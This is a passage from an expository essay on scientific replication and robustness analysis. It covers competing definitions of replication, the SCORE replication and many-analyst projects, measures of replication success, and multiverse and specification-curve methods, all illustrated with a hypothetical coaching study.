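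This turns Chambers's complaint about bias into a test researchers can apply to themselves. Before the team in city A sets its spoken problems, it should decide whether a gap of zero would make it doubt that coaching works. If it would conclude only that coaching doesn't help with spoken problems, it is testing how far the finding generalises. Nosek and Errington think many conceptual replications are really tests of this sort. They allow new methods, but a new method can be a fair test only when researchers understand the effect well enough to know which details matter. Otherwise, following the original procedure is safest.

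The definition also seems to exclude some studies that copy the original perfectly. Suppose a team repeats the coaching study with only 9 pupils in each group. The team would almost certainly find nothing significant even if coaching added 5 points. A null result would therefore be no reason to doubt the original, so the study would not count as a replication under Nosek and Errington's definition.

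New knowledge can change whether a study counts as a replication. Otto Loewi, who won a Nobel Prize in 1936, showed in experiments on frogs that a nerve acts on the heart by releasing a chemical. Later attempts to repeat the experiment failed, including some of his own. Eventually researchers realised that he had used winter frogs, and that the hearts of summer frogs are much less sensitive to the chemical. The summer attempts, which had looked like replications, were therefore studies of something else.

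Original authors can abuse this reasoning, because after a failure they can always suggest that some unnoticed condition was different. Nosek and Errington want researchers to commit themselves before they see the results, and when it is unclear whether an excuse is honest, they can only suggest replicating again. They also accept that people will disagree about whether a particular study is a replication. That is a problem if the word is meant to settle arguments, since the original authors have the most to lose from committing themselves.

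### Replication as resampling

In *What Is a Replication?*, Machery (2020) tries to define replication in terms of the original experiment's design. He uses statisticians' distinction between random and fixed factors. A random factor is a part of the experiment whose instances represent a larger population, as the 400 pupils represent all the pupils in city A. A fixed factor is one that the researchers chose for its own sake, such as the coaching programme. In Machery's account, a replication draws new instances of the random factors to assess how reliable the original experiment was.

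A replication can clearly use new pupils. If the team wanted to learn about coaching in general, its tutors stood in for all the tutors a school might hire, so a replication could use new tutors too. It could also use a new test if the researchers regarded the original as one of many that would have measured the skill equally well. Under those conditions, an ordinary replication could change all three. But if the researchers cared about that test in particular, changing it makes the study an extension. Either way, a "conceptual" replication is not a separate kind of study. Machery concludes that the notion is confused, and that psychologists should stop arguing about which kind of replication is better.

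But researchers seldom say which features they treat as random. The original coaching analysis treats the pupils as random and ignores the tutors. A single test also can't show how much the result would vary from one test to another, even if the team thinks of that test as a random draw.

Other philosophers have doubted that the account adds much. Fletcher, Jones and Rothman (2021), in *Discussion*, argue that its implications for the purposes and types of replication barely differ from those of existing accounts, which define replications by their function. They also think it is too restrictive about what researchers can generalise from a replication. Matarese, in *Against the Resampling Account of Replication*, defends the distinction between direct and conceptual replication as meaningful and calls Machery's proposal a misleading "semantic shift".

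### The Obama study

*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example that separates these views. In it, an American study of political behaviour from 2009 used President Obama as its stimulus, meaning what the researchers presented to participants. A team that repeats the study today could use Obama again, the current US president, or the leader of the country where the participants live. To make the example concrete, suppose that participants in 2009 liked a policy more when the researchers told them that Obama supported it.

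Chambers wants researchers to repeat the original as closely as possible, which suggests using Obama again. But Obama is now a former president, and participants might react to him differently, so following the same procedure might reproduce the experiment poorly. Zwaan and colleagues discuss a similar case, a study of how distraction affects people's answers to questions about current events, such as who the president is. They would update the questions and still call the study a direct replication. That seems right, because nobody thinks the effect of distraction depends on who the president is, but the effect in the Obama study might.

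Nosek and Errington think the choice depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is that Americans follow the sitting president, the team should use the current one and accept a null result as evidence against the claim. If the claim is about Obama personally, a study with a different president wouldn't test it. If the 2009 authors wrote only that endorsements by political leaders change people's opinions, all three options could qualify. If the original paper doesn't make clear which claim it is testing, the new team has to decide for the authors.

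On Machery's account, a study with another leader is a replication only if the original researchers treated Obama as one draw from a population of leaders. They used only him, so they probably didn't, and the new study would be an extension. This answer is more definite, but the participants are a random factor, and nobody can draw a new sample of Americans from 2009. Unless the researchers regard the year as unimportant, they can't replicate the study. Clemens's rule has a similar result, because it puts the burden of proof on whoever says that 17 years made no difference.

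Tyner and colleagues had to settle questions like this for every paper they studied, and they broadly followed Nosek and Errington, two of those colleagues. They told each team to design a good-faith test of the original claim and allowed changes to the method that improved the test. Before each study began, independent reviewers examined its design, as did an original author where one was willing.

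### When two results agree

Suppose everyone accepts the second coaching study in city A as a replication. Its gap of 2 points isn't significant and the original gap of 5 points is, but the 95% interval for the difference between the two gaps runs from −3.9 to 9.9, so the results are compatible. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Hal Stern showed more generally in 2006 that the difference between a significant result and a non-significant one need not be significant.

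The interval is also so wide that "compatible" doesn't mean much, since the true effects in the two studies could differ by several points. A larger second study would narrow it only partly. If the second team tested so many pupils that its estimate of 2 had no error, the original estimate would still have a standard error of 2.5, and the interval for the difference would run from −1.9 to 7.9. A study that precise would significantly contradict the original only if it found a gap below 0.1 points or above 9.9.

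So the second team could learn a lot about whether coaching works in city A but little about whether the original estimate was wrong. Whether a replication "succeeded" often depends on which of these questions the researchers are asking.

### 274 claims

Tyner and colleagues asked both questions about a large part of social science as part of SCORE, a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA funded to find ways of predicting which published claims will hold up. They started from a random sample of 3,900 papers, published between 2009 and 2018 in business, economics, education, political science, psychology and sociology, and made 1,500 of them eligible for replication. Teams began work on 198 papers and finished 164, which contained 274 claims. For 98 of the 164 papers they collected new data, and for the other 66 they used existing data that the original authors hadn't used.

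The papers with completed replications were no longer a random sample, because each replication required a team with the right expertise and enough money. Psychology accounted for 24% of the original sample but 35% of the completed papers.

The new results were statistically significant in the original direction for 151 of the 274 claims, or 55.1%. The figure was 49.3% when every paper counted equally, however many of its claims the teams tested. Another 40.4% of papers had null results, and in 9.7% the new result was significant in the opposite direction. Success rates ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education, but the differences between fields could be due to chance.

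The median effect size also fell, from a correlation of 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. On the coaching study's scale, this is like a gap of about 13 points shrinking to 5.

Some shrinkage was inevitable, since the project chose only claims with positive results, and significant results tend to exaggerate the true effect. The median replication had 99.6% power to detect the original effect, but a study with that much power has only about 64% power to detect an effect half as large, and about 45% power to detect one 40% as large. The median replication effect was 40% of the median original, so some of the failed replications were probably testing real effects that were smaller than originally reported.

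Holzmeister and colleagues recommend that a replication have 90% power to detect between half and two-thirds of the original effect. If the original result is only just significant, as the coaching result is, this requires a sample six to ten times as large as the original. The second coaching team would have needed up to about 4,000 pupils instead of 400.

### Thirteen measures of success

Significance in the original direction is only one way to define success. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 measures, and the share of papers that succeeded ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%, with a median of 49.3%. The table shows eight of these measures for the coaching study. One column keeps the second team's sample at 400 pupils, and another raises it to 3,200 with the same 2-point gap, which cuts the standard error from 2.5 points to about 0.9. The last column gives the share of papers that succeeded in the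 SCORE project.

| Measure | The replication succeeds if | 400 pupils | 3,200 pupils | SCORE papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significance | The new gap is significant, in the original direction | No | Yes | 49.3% |
| New interval | The original gap lies in the new study's 95% interval | Yes | No | 28.6% |
| Original interval | The new gap lies in the original study's 95% interval | Yes | Yes | 38.6% |
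| Prediction interval | The new gap lies in a 95% interval that allows for error in both studies | Yes | Yes | 51.2% |
| Meta-analysis | The pooled gap is significant, in the original direction | Barely | Yes | 74.8% |
| Small telescopes | The new gap isn't significantly smaller than one the original study had a 33% chance of detecting | Yes | No | 69.3% |
| Replication Bayes factor | An effect like the original explains the new data better than no effect does | No | Yes | 49.5% |
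| Sceptical P value | The new data conflict with the beliefs of someone who doubted the original result | No | No | 48.6% |

The two estimates are 5 and 2 in both columns, but four of the eight verdicts change, and not all in the same direction. The larger study has enough power to make a 2-point gap significant, so it confirms that coaching works. Its interval is also narrow enough to exclude the original estimate of 5, so by that measure it contradicts the original. By contrast, a replication with only 20 pupils in total would have an interval about 44 points wide, which would contain almost any original estimate.

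This helps explain the range in the SCORE results. The replications usually had larger samples than the originals, so their intervals were narrow and often excluded the original estimate. Measures that compare effect sizes can count a replication as a failure when its effect is much larger than the original effect. Meta-analysis is the most lenient measure because it combines the new evidence with the original evidence, which was positive in every case.

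*A New Standard for the Analysis and Design of Replication Studies* (2018) argues against relying on significance alone and against methods that take the original result at face value, since people repeat a study to find out whether they should. The sceptical P value was designed to address this. It starts from a person whose prior doubts are just strong enough to leave the original result unconvincing, and measures how far the new data conflict with those doubts. The test is demanding when the original evidence is weak. With 400 pupils, the second coaching team would have needed a gap of about 6 points to pass, more than the original team found.

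Even measures with the same name can have different thresholds for success. Tyner and colleagues counted a replication Bayes factor as a success if it favoured the original effect by any amount. The larger coaching study meets this criterion, with a ratio of about 2.3 to 1, but fails by the standard of other researchers, who require a ratio of at least 3.

Lakens (2026), in *There are 13 ways to analyse a replication study*, thinks reporting the median of 13 measures makes no sense, since nobody would analyse an original study in 13 ways and take the median. He argues that the analysis should depend on the question. If the original authors claimed an effect because their result was significant, researchers should ask whether new data support that claim by the same criterion. If the authors also took the size of the effect seriously, researchers should test whether the original and new effect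 sizes differ by a meaningful amount. These tests use two of the 13 measures, and the other 11 are for different questions.

Lakens's approach works well when the replication is large. For the 400-pupil coaching study, it produces a non-significant result and a comparison too imprecise to interpret. The approach also assumes that original findings have known error rates. In fields where authors try several analyses and journals prefer significant results, the real false positive rate can be well above the stated 5%.

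*Replicability* (2025) argues that showing an effect isn't exactly zero has little scientific value, and that researchers should test whether it exceeds some threshold of relevance. The same applies to the difference between an original study and its replication, because some variation between studies is unavoidable. Suppose the ministry decides that coaching is worth paying for only if it adds at least 3 points. The original study, with an interval from 0.1 to 9.9, and the larger replication, with an interval from 0.3 to 3.7, both found significant effects, but neither establishes that coaching adds that much.

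### How much one replication can settle

In *Evaluation of replication success*, van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026) studied how measures of success perform with sample sizes like those in SCORE, and found that none they examined could reliably show whether a replication had succeeded. They concluded that one original study and one replication often don't contain enough information to judge this. The problem affects most of SCORE, since 259 of its 274 claims had only one replication.

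Another estimate makes a single replication seem much more decisive. Dreber and others, cited by Holzmeister and colleagues, used an earlier project that repeated about 100 psychology studies. They estimated that a successful replication raised the median probability that a hypothesis was true from 56% to 98%, while a failed one reduced it to 6%.

A failed replication can be that damaging only if it would probably have detected a real effect. Suppose someone starts out 56% confident that coaching adds 5 points and 44% confident that it adds nothing. The 400-pupil study had about a 52% chance of detecting a 5-point effect, so its non-significant result should reduce their confidence only to about 39%. If the possible effect were 2 points instead of 5, their confidence should fall only to about 54%.

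Van Aert and colleagues therefore estimated the size of each effect instead, by combining the original study with its replication. Simple pooling overstates the effect if the original was published because its result was significant, so some of their methods correct for that selection. The combined estimates were much closer to the replications than to the originals. Depending on the method, the combined effect differed significantly from zero in 59.2% to 81.3% of the pairs. Someone could therefore use the SCORE data to report that about half of the findings failed to replicate, or that most of the effects exist but are much smaller than originally reported.

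Simple pooling gives a coaching effect of 3.5 points. If the first team would have published only a significant result, correcting for this lowers the best estimate to below 2 points, which is less than either team found. The correction is this large because when a true effect is small, estimates that reach significance tend to do so only barely, as the original estimate of 5 points did.

Buzbas and Devezer (2026), in *The Difference Between "Replicable" and "Not Replicable" Is Not Itself Scientifically Replicable*, raise another problem, this one with replication rates. Suppose 100 teams each run their own version of the coaching study, with their own tutors and materials, and 50 of them get a significant result. Every version may have had a 50% chance of success, or half may have been certain to work and the other half certain to fail. If each team reports a single yes or no, the data are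 identical in both cases. Buzbas and Devezer prove that such verdicts contain no information about how much the versions differ, however many teams take part.

Buzbas and Devezer go further and argue that nobody can reliably tell apart a result that replicates 80% of the time and one that replicates 20% of the time, even with an impractically large number of replications. But that conclusion comes from a model in which all the repeats of a finding share one version of the experiment, and they acknowledge that replication projects don't work that way. In their more realistic model, where each team makes its own choices, the estimate of the average rate becomes more precise as replications accumulate. The SCORE figure of 49.3% is therefore a reasonable estimate of an average, with an interval from 43.8% to 54.7%. Because it covers claims as different as an economic forecast and a laboratory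 experiment, it is not the chance that any particular claim will replicate.

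## Changing the analysis to test robustness

A close repeat of a study copies any questionable choice in the original analysis. To test such a choice, researchers have to change the analysis, usually while using the original data. If the coached pupils still do better under a dozen different analyses, most readers will trust the coaching result more. How much more depends on why agreement between different methods counts as evidence.

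### Truth from false models

Every mathematical model of a living population leaves things out, so a result may come from the biology or from the simplifications. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, the population biologist Richard Levins (1966) proposed treating the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If the models gave similar results, he called the result a robust theorem, and he wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies".

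Levins's example concerns a species' niche, the range of conditions in which it can live. One of his models has two habitats and a set of possible body types, each suited to a particular environment. Another lets the environment vary continuously and gives the species a fixed total of fitness to spread across it. The third adds simple genetics, with one gene that has two versions. In all three, enough unpredictable variation in the environment favours a broader niche. By contrast, a standard equation for population growth implies that species with a higher natural rate of increase have smaller average populations, but adding a term for deaths from outside predators can reverse this. Levins therefore called the result fragile and said that biologists couldn't assert it as fact.

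The philosopher William Wimsatt extended the idea to experiments, measurements and everyday perception. For example, people believe a table is real partly because the edges they see match the edges they feel. *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (Wimsatt 1981) describes the procedure in four steps: find several independent ways of deriving or measuring something, look for what stays the same across them, work out how far the agreement extends and what it depends on, and explain the cases where it fails.

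Wimsatt also gave a mathematical reason to value agreement. If m routes to a conclusion each have a probability p of failing, and the failures are independent, the probability that all of them fail is pᵐ. With three routes that each fail 20% of the time, it is only 0.8%. If the three were instead steps in a single chain of reasoning, where every step has to work, the chain would fail almost half the time. But Wimsatt warned of "illusory robustness", where people wrongly assume that the routes are independent.

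Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober criticised Levins's argument in 1993. Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, summarised their objection as three cases, in each of which every model implies the same result. If researchers know that one of the models is true, the result is true. If they know that all the models are false, or don't know whether any is true, the agreement doesn't prove the result. Levins's "lies" seem to belong to the case where every model is false.

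*Robustness analysis* (Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen 2023) discusses Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which shows the force of the objection. The model places agents from two groups on a checkerboard and lets them move. Even if they want only a third of their neighbours to be like themselves, they end up in separate neighbourhoods. A result that holds however far the agents can see across the board tells us about real cities only if one of those versions of the model describes real cities well enough.

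Levins replied that a model is rarely true or false as a whole. Several models may share a core C but make different simplifications, V₁, V₂ and so on. If C implies a result R when combined with each simplification, then C implies R whenever at least one of them holds. If the simplifications cover every admissible possibility, C implies R by itself. If they cover a wide range of possibilities but not all of them, there is still reason to think that C usually implies R.

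This is a good reply, but it defends a more modest claim than the slogan. Agreement shows that the result follows from the shared part, while evidence for the shared part has to come from observation. Houkes and Vaesen, in *Robust!*, make the same point about families of models. If every model in a family assumes a frictionless surface, their agreement is no reason to believe that the real surface is frictionless. Likewise, if every analysis of the coaching data relies on the same test and the same record of who was coached, agreement among them shows that the finding doesn't depend on the choices that varied, but it isn't evidence that the records are right.

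### Regressions are not independent instruments

In *Some varieties of robustness* (2006), the philosopher James Woodward distinguishes four things that people call "robust". An inference is robust if it survives alternative specifications. A derivation is robust if a model gives the same prediction under different assumptions, which was Levins's concern. A measurement is robust if different procedures give the same value. The fourth kind helps to distinguish causal relationships from mere correlations. Woodward warned that people who confuse these kinds may defend one with arguments that work only for another.

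The most impressive cases of robustness come from measurement. In the early twentieth century the physicist Jean Perrin estimated Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance, in many different ways, including one that used the jittering of tiny grains in a liquid. *Robustness and Independent Evidence* quotes the philosopher Wesley Salmon's view that such agreement would be "miraculous" if matter were not made of molecules and atoms. Readers may be similarly impressed when an economist reports that a coefficient stays positive in eight regressions. But the regressions are usually rival descriptions of the same data, at most one of which is right, rather than separate measurements like Perrin's. According to Houkes and Vaesen, Woodward concluded that agreement among such regressions justifies belief only if they cover every possibility, and in practice they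 never do.

Dethier, in *The Unity of Robustness*, objects to drawing such a sharp line. Two methods with contradictory assumptions can still both give accurate answers, as Newtonian physics and general relativity do for most everyday motion. What matters is how the *results* go together. A piece of evidence is strong if it is much more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false, and the ratio of those probabilities measures its strength. For two pieces of evidence, Dethier uses this formula:

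combined ratio = first ratio × second ratio × correction

The correction compares how strongly the two results are associated when the hypothesis is true with how strongly they are associated when it is false. If the results are independent in both cases, the correction is 1.

If coaching adds 5 points, a study with 400 pupils finds a significant gain 52% of the time. If coaching adds nothing, the study finds one 2.5% of the time, so a significant gain is nearly 21 times as likely if coaching works. If a second team then tests 400 new pupils and also finds a significant gain, the ratios multiply to about 430. If the original team instead reanalyses its own data, the two estimates might have a correlation of 0.9, close to what adding the earlier scores to the regression would produce. Both analyses would then find a significant gain about 44% of the time if coaching works and 1.5% of the time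 if it doesn't. The combined ratio is only about 30, so the reanalysis adds a little evidence, much less than a second study would.

The argument from agreement therefore works only for methods whose errors are independent, and analyses of one dataset share their largest source of error. Perhaps the coached group happened, by luck, to contain more pupils who slept well before the test. Every specification would then include their extra marks. Adjusting for earlier scores can remove the part of the luck that is reflected in those scores, as it did when the gap fell from 5 points to 3, but luck that nobody recorded can be removed only by testing new pupils, not by changing the specification.

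Repeat studies have the opposite weakness. Dethier points out that repeating an experiment reduces sampling error, potentially almost to zero, but leaves any flaw in the instrument unchanged. A repeat study with 40,000 pupils would still have any bias caused by keen parents, while reanalysing the data from the original 400 might reveal it.

We learn most from a reanalysis when it disagrees with the original result. Houkes and colleagues note that a result's fragility can be as informative as its robustness, because it shows which assumption the result depends on. Authors rarely run their own checks to find this out. Gelman (2017) thinks robustness checks are usually meant to show, often to editors and referees, that the main analysis is fine, and he admits to having used them this way himself. Authors can choose checks they expect to pass, just as critics can search for one that fails.

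### Running every reasonable analysis

Several methods require researchers to report a whole set of analyses, with the aim of removing their freedom to choose which ones to report. The economist Edward Leamer was an early advocate of this approach. In the 1970s Isaac Ehrlich claimed to have shown that capital punishment deters murder, and many papers followed, each showing that his result depended on some choice of variables or observations. Leamer thought these studies were haphazard and wanted economists to test systematically how fragile their results were.

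In Leamer's best-known procedure, extreme bounds analysis, the researcher chooses the variable of interest and the variables that belong in every regression, then lists as doubtful any others that might matter. The researcher estimates the effect with different combinations of the doubtful variables and reports the highest and lowest results. If one is positive and the other negative, the finding is fragile. Leamer wanted analysts to vary many other things, including the form of the equation and the assumptions about measurement error. According to the book chapter *Robustness*, his followers almost always varied only the list of explanatory variables.

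The test is also harsh, since one strange regression among thousands is enough for it to classify a finding as fragile. Critics add that an estimate should change when a regression omits an important variable, so wide bounds may show only that some of the regressions were badly specified.

Sara Steegen, Francis Tuerlinckx, Andrew Gelman and Wolf Vanpaemel introduced *multiverse analysis* in 2016. Researchers make many decisions before they fit any model, such as whom to exclude and how to turn raw answers into categories. In a multiverse analysis, the analyst lists the reasonable options for each decision, creates a dataset for every combination that makes sense, runs the same test on each dataset, and displays all the P values. Steegen and colleagues tried this on a study that linked women's religious and political attitudes to the menstrual cycle. They could defend several ways of deciding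 which days counted as fertile and which women counted as single, and for several outcomes these choices largely determined whether the result was significant.

In 2020, Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson published a related method called *specification curve analysis*. First, the researcher lists the specifications that are valid tests of the question and don't duplicate one another. Next, they plot the estimates in order of size, with a chart underneath showing which choices produced each one. Finally, they test all the specifications jointly by calculating how often a set of results this strong would appear if there were no effect. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson applied the method to a study claiming that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people, and only a small fraction of the 1,728 specifications they ran gave a significant effect.

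### Twelve analyses of the coaching data

Suppose a lottery assigned 200 of the 400 pupils to coaching, and 40 of those 200 missed most of their sessions. A few of the test questions were ambiguously worded. An analyst could reasonably consider three sets of covariates (the variables a regression adjusts for), two rules for excluding pupils and two ways of scoring the test, which makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 specifications. The table gives the gap in points for each. A dagger marks a statistically significant result.

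| Pupils included | Questions counted | No covariates | Earlier scores | Earlier scores, age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 400 | All | 5.0† | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| All 400 | Ambiguous ones dropped | 4.6 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Without the 40 absentees | All | 7.0† | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Without the 40 absentees | Ambiguous ones dropped | 6.5† | 3.6 | 3.8 |

The number of positive or significant estimates is a poor measure of support for the claim. All 12 gaps are positive, but the estimates come from the same pupils, so they could all be too high together. The share that are significant, three of 12, depends on which options the analyst happened to list. Adding four more sets of covariates that include earlier scores would reduce that share without adding any information about coaching.

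A better approach is to see which choices change the estimate. Dropping the ambiguous questions lowers the gap by about 0.4 points on average, and adjusting for age and sex hardly changes it. Excluding the absentees raises it by about 1.3 points. Adjusting for earlier scores matters most, cutting the average gap from nearly 6 points to about 3.4. The original estimate of 5 points is the third highest of the 12. The coached pupils did better in every version of the analysis, but how much better depends heavily on whether it allows for their head start.

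The joint test shows whether the results as a whole could easily be luck. It is simplest for the six specifications that keep all 400 pupils, which together have a median gap of 3.1 points. The analyst randomly shuffles the labels "coached" and "uncoached" among the pupils, which removes any real effect of coaching, then runs all six specifications and records the median gap. After doing this thousands of times, the analyst counts how often the shuffled median is at least 3.1 points from zero. In these data, that would happen about one time in six. The original P value of 4.6% made the result look more surprising because it came from one of the more favourable specifications.

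Simonsohn and colleagues also offer other summaries, such as the number of significant results in the main direction. Whichever summary the analyst uses, they run the same specifications on every shuffled dataset as on the real one, so the test allows for the correlation between the specifications' results. It can't detect an error that all the specifications share, such as a teacher leaking the questions to the coached pupils. Shuffling is also suitable only if something like a lottery assigned the coaching. For other data, Simonsohn and colleagues subtract the estimated effect from the outcomes to create data with no effect, and then draw new samples from those data.

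### Choices that change the question

The table has a flaw that Marco Del Giudice and Steven Gangestad described in 2021. Multiverse methods treat the options at each decision as interchangeable, but many are not. Excluding the absentees changes which effect is being estimated, even though it looks like minor data cleaning. The upper half of the table estimates the effect of being given a place on the programme. The lower half compares the coached pupils who kept attending with everyone in the uncoached group, including pupils who would also have stopped attending. The median of all 12 estimates, 3.9 points, doesn't estimate either effect.

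Some choices bias the estimates. Suppose an analysis of a coaching programme adjusts for how much homework the pupils did during it. If coaching works by getting pupils to do more homework, this adjustment removes part of the effect the study set out to measure. Running every specification with and without the adjustment would double the number of estimates, and half of them would be too low, which could make a real effect look fragile. A large table of specifications that share a bias could also make a false effect look solid to readers who don't check what is in it.

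Del Giudice and Gangestad recommend sorting decisions before running any analyses. Equivalent options can go in the same grid. If there is good reason to think one option is better, the analyst should use only that one. If nobody knows whether the options are equivalent, the analyst should explore them in separate grids. The coaching table then splits into two. Estimates with all 400 pupils run from 2.7 to 5.0, with a median of 3.1, and those without the absentees run from 3.6 to 7.0, with a median of about 4. If parents, rather than a lottery, had decided which pupils got coaching, the analyst would also have to drop the column without covariates, and the estimates for all 400 pupils would run only from 2.7 to 3.2.

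Defenders of these methods can reply that the rules already forbid the worst cases. Simonsohn and colleagues ask for specifications that are valid tests of the same question, so a grid that adjusts for homework misuses the method. That answers part of the objection, but someone still has to decide what the question is. "Coaching raises pupils' scores" leaves open whether absentees count. Sorting the specifications also restores some of the freedom these methods were designed to remove, because authors could protect a finding by declaring inconvenient options inferior. Publishing the reasons for each exclusion would help, since critics could put the excluded options back and see whether the result changed.

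### Giving the data to other people

Letting many researchers analyse the same data independently is another way to find out which choices they consider reasonable. Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues published the best-known early example in 2018, in which 29 teams used one dataset to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a significant effect and nine did not. The estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 (slightly lower odds of a red card for players with darker skin) to 2.93 (nearly three times the odds).

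A many-analyst study shows the choices people actually make, while a multiverse analysis includes combinations that perhaps nobody would choose. A many-analyst study also needs far more people. The early projects may have exaggerated how much analysts disagree, because their organisers could pick topics where they expected disagreement.

Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, randomly sampled 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018 from the SCORE programme and selected one statistically significant claim from each. They gave at least five analysts the original paper and data for each claim and asked them to test it as they thought best and report one main result. Altogether, 457 analysts carried out 504 reanalyses. The sample left out any paper whose published result SCORE had tried and failed to reproduce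 with the original analysis, so differences from the published results should mostly reflect analytical choices, not mistakes in the originals.

To compare results, the project converted them to Cohen's d, which expresses an effect in standard deviations, as the common scale for the coaching tests does. Only 34% of the reanalyses came within 0.05 of the original effect, the margin the project had set in advance, and 57% came within 0.20. In the coaching data, these margins are 1.25 points and 5 points. Four of the other 11 specifications in the table fall within 1.25 points of the original 5.0-point gain, and all 11 fall within 5 points. The wide margin is very lenient for an effect of that size, since even a reanalysis that found no gain would pass.

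Agreement on conclusions was better, since analysts can agree that an effect exists without agreeing on how big it is. In 74% of reanalyses the analyst reached the same conclusion as the original paper, in 24% they found no effect or couldn't tell, and in 2% they found an effect in the opposite direction. More than half of the analysts supported the original conclusion for 80 of the 100 claims, and all of them did for 34. If each analyst had independently had a 74% chance of agreeing, all five would have agreed on only about 22% of claims, so the disagreement was concentrated in some of the claims.

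Experiments held up better than observational studies, where researchers measure what happens without assigning anyone to a treatment. Nearly half of the experimental claims had unanimous support, compared with fewer than a third of the observational ones. Analysts reached the original conclusion 13 percentage points more often for experiments. One plausible reason is that experiments involve fewer variables and fewer decisions about them. Random assignment probably also contributes, because it makes estimates with and without covariates agree on average, as in the coaching lottery. Aczel and colleagues describe all their comparisons as exploratory, and experiments still varied a good deal.

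Poor statistical skill doesn't seem to explain why some analysts' results differed from the originals. Aczel and colleagues found no sign that self-rated experts' results agreed more with the originals, although most participants rated themselves highly. Other researchers reviewed a subset of the analyses, and those they rated as high quality agreed with the originals slightly less often than those they rated as medium. Larger samples didn't increase agreement either, which makes sense because more data reduce sampling error but don't determine which specification is right.

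The effects also shrank, from a median of 0.43 in the original studies to 0.35 in the reanalyses. The original authors may have preferred analyses with larger effects, or the reanalysts may have wanted to find something new. Selecting only significant claims could also produce this pattern, without bias on either side. The fall is modest compared with the SCORE replications, whose median effect was 40% of the original. The comparison is rough because the two projects measured effects differently and used different sets of papers. Still, one would expect effects to shrink less in reanalyses, because they reuse samples that may have overstated the effect by chance, while replications draw new ones.

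Reading the original paper may have influenced the reanalysts, so analysts who had never seen it might have differed more. Five people per claim is also too few to show the full range of choices. Since a reanalyst can make a poor choice, not every disagreement means the original has a problem.

Aczel and colleagues argue that preregistration, in which researchers commit to an analysis before seeing the results, wouldn't show whether a claim depends on the choice of analysis. It stops researchers from picking the most flattering analysis, but the one they registered is still one of many. Replication wouldn't show this either if each new team repeats the original analysis. They suggest combining replication with reanalysis. Suppose a claim holds under one analysis but not under another. If the same split appears in several new samples, the choice of analysis matters, and theorists have something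 to explain. If a different analysis supports the claim each time, the split in the first dataset was probably noise.

### Replication as one kind of robustness analysis

Some philosophers go further and reject the distinction between replication and robustness analysis. Irvine (2021), in *The role of replication studies in theory building*, classes every replication study as a robustness analysis because, like Wimsatt's other cases, it tests whether a result stays the same when researchers change how they obtained it. Irvine also accepts the view that all replications in psychology are conceptual to some degree, since people and circumstances are never quite the same twice. On this account, direct and conceptual replications differ only in how *causally independent* they are of the original, meaning how different a route they use to measure the same thing.

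Researchers need to understand an effect already to judge how independent two studies of it are, because counting the differences between the studies won't establish this. A team might have to translate every question to get the same psychological reaction in another country, yet the new study would still work in the same way as the old one. Changing a single feature, on the other hand, might make the new study work quite differently.

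If Irvine is right, the repeat study would lose the special place that Clemens's rule gives it. Clemens wants to know when somebody has made a mistake, whereas Irvine wants to know what a result implies about a theory, and a more independent study is more valuable for that purpose. We would learn more from the new test in city A, which Clemens refuses to call a replication, than from giving the old test to another 400 pupils.

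Agreement between close copies of a study would also be weaker evidence than people suppose. Irvine gives the example of the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault, who compared types of thermometer in the 1840s and found that air thermometers agreed with one another best. He recognised that this didn't show they measured temperature accurately. Similarly, a coaching programme could raise scores in every repeat study simply by teaching the format of the test.

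Even conceptual replications usually share theoretical assumptions with the original studies, so Irvine thinks they give weaker support than their reputation suggests. They help most when researchers already know roughly how each method goes wrong. Irvine describes a comparison of two measures of poverty, one based on income and the other on whether people can afford their society's customary way of life. Researchers expected the second to undercount poor older people. Once they allowed for this, the two measures identified similar groups, which supported both the measures and the researchers' expectation about the error.

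Irvine's most radical conclusion is that parts of psychology don't have enough theory to design a replication that everyone would accept as a fair test. She thinks researchers in those areas should treat their attempts as exploratory studies and follow them with further testing, instead of announcing successes and failures. She cites a persuasion experiment that failed to replicate. Another team listed possible reasons for the failure, then deliberately varied those factors to see if they explained it. Researchers at nine sites later repeated the second team's study, and only some of its findings held up.

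That is a good way to learn why results differ, but it could also make weak findings very hard to reject. Irvine herself says that if there is always another explanation for a failure, replication attempts can never be informative. The proposal also gives little weight to sampling luck, the error that a close repeat is best suited to detect. A team needs very little theory of learning to coach 4,000 new pupils in city A in the same way and give them the same test. The result would show whether the original 5 points depended on which 400 children took part, which none of the 12 analyses in the table can show. It wouldn't reveal why coaching works.

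## How fields came to use the same words in opposite senses

Clemens and Irvine disagree about how much the word "replication" should cover. Many researchers also use the word "reproduction", which some apply to what others call replication. Barba's *Terminologies for Reproducible Research* (2018) describes a 2011 workshop on scientific computing where two speakers in a row defined the words in opposite ways. Most of these definitions made sense in the fields where they began, because each field had its own reason to doubt a result.

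### Chemists and the spread between laboratories

A titration measures the concentration of a solution by adding a second solution until the two have fully reacted. Repeated titrations rarely give exactly the same answer. Plesser (2018), in *Reproducibility vs. Replicability*, quotes a standard textbook in which a student does five titrations in quick succession with the same solutions and glassware. The spread of the results is the method's *repeatability*. If different people do the five titrations in different laboratories with their own glassware, the spread is the method's *reproducibility*.

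Metrology, the science of measurement, uses the same pair of words, and its official vocabulary comes from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM). Under JCGM's *repeatability condition of measurement*, the procedure, operators, equipment and location stay the same, and the measurements are taken within a short time. For reproducibility, JCGM requires different operators, equipment and locations. Both words describe an amount, so a method's reproducibility might be given in millilitres rather than as a pass or fail.

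The model in ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results*, an international standard, has three parts:

result = m + B + e

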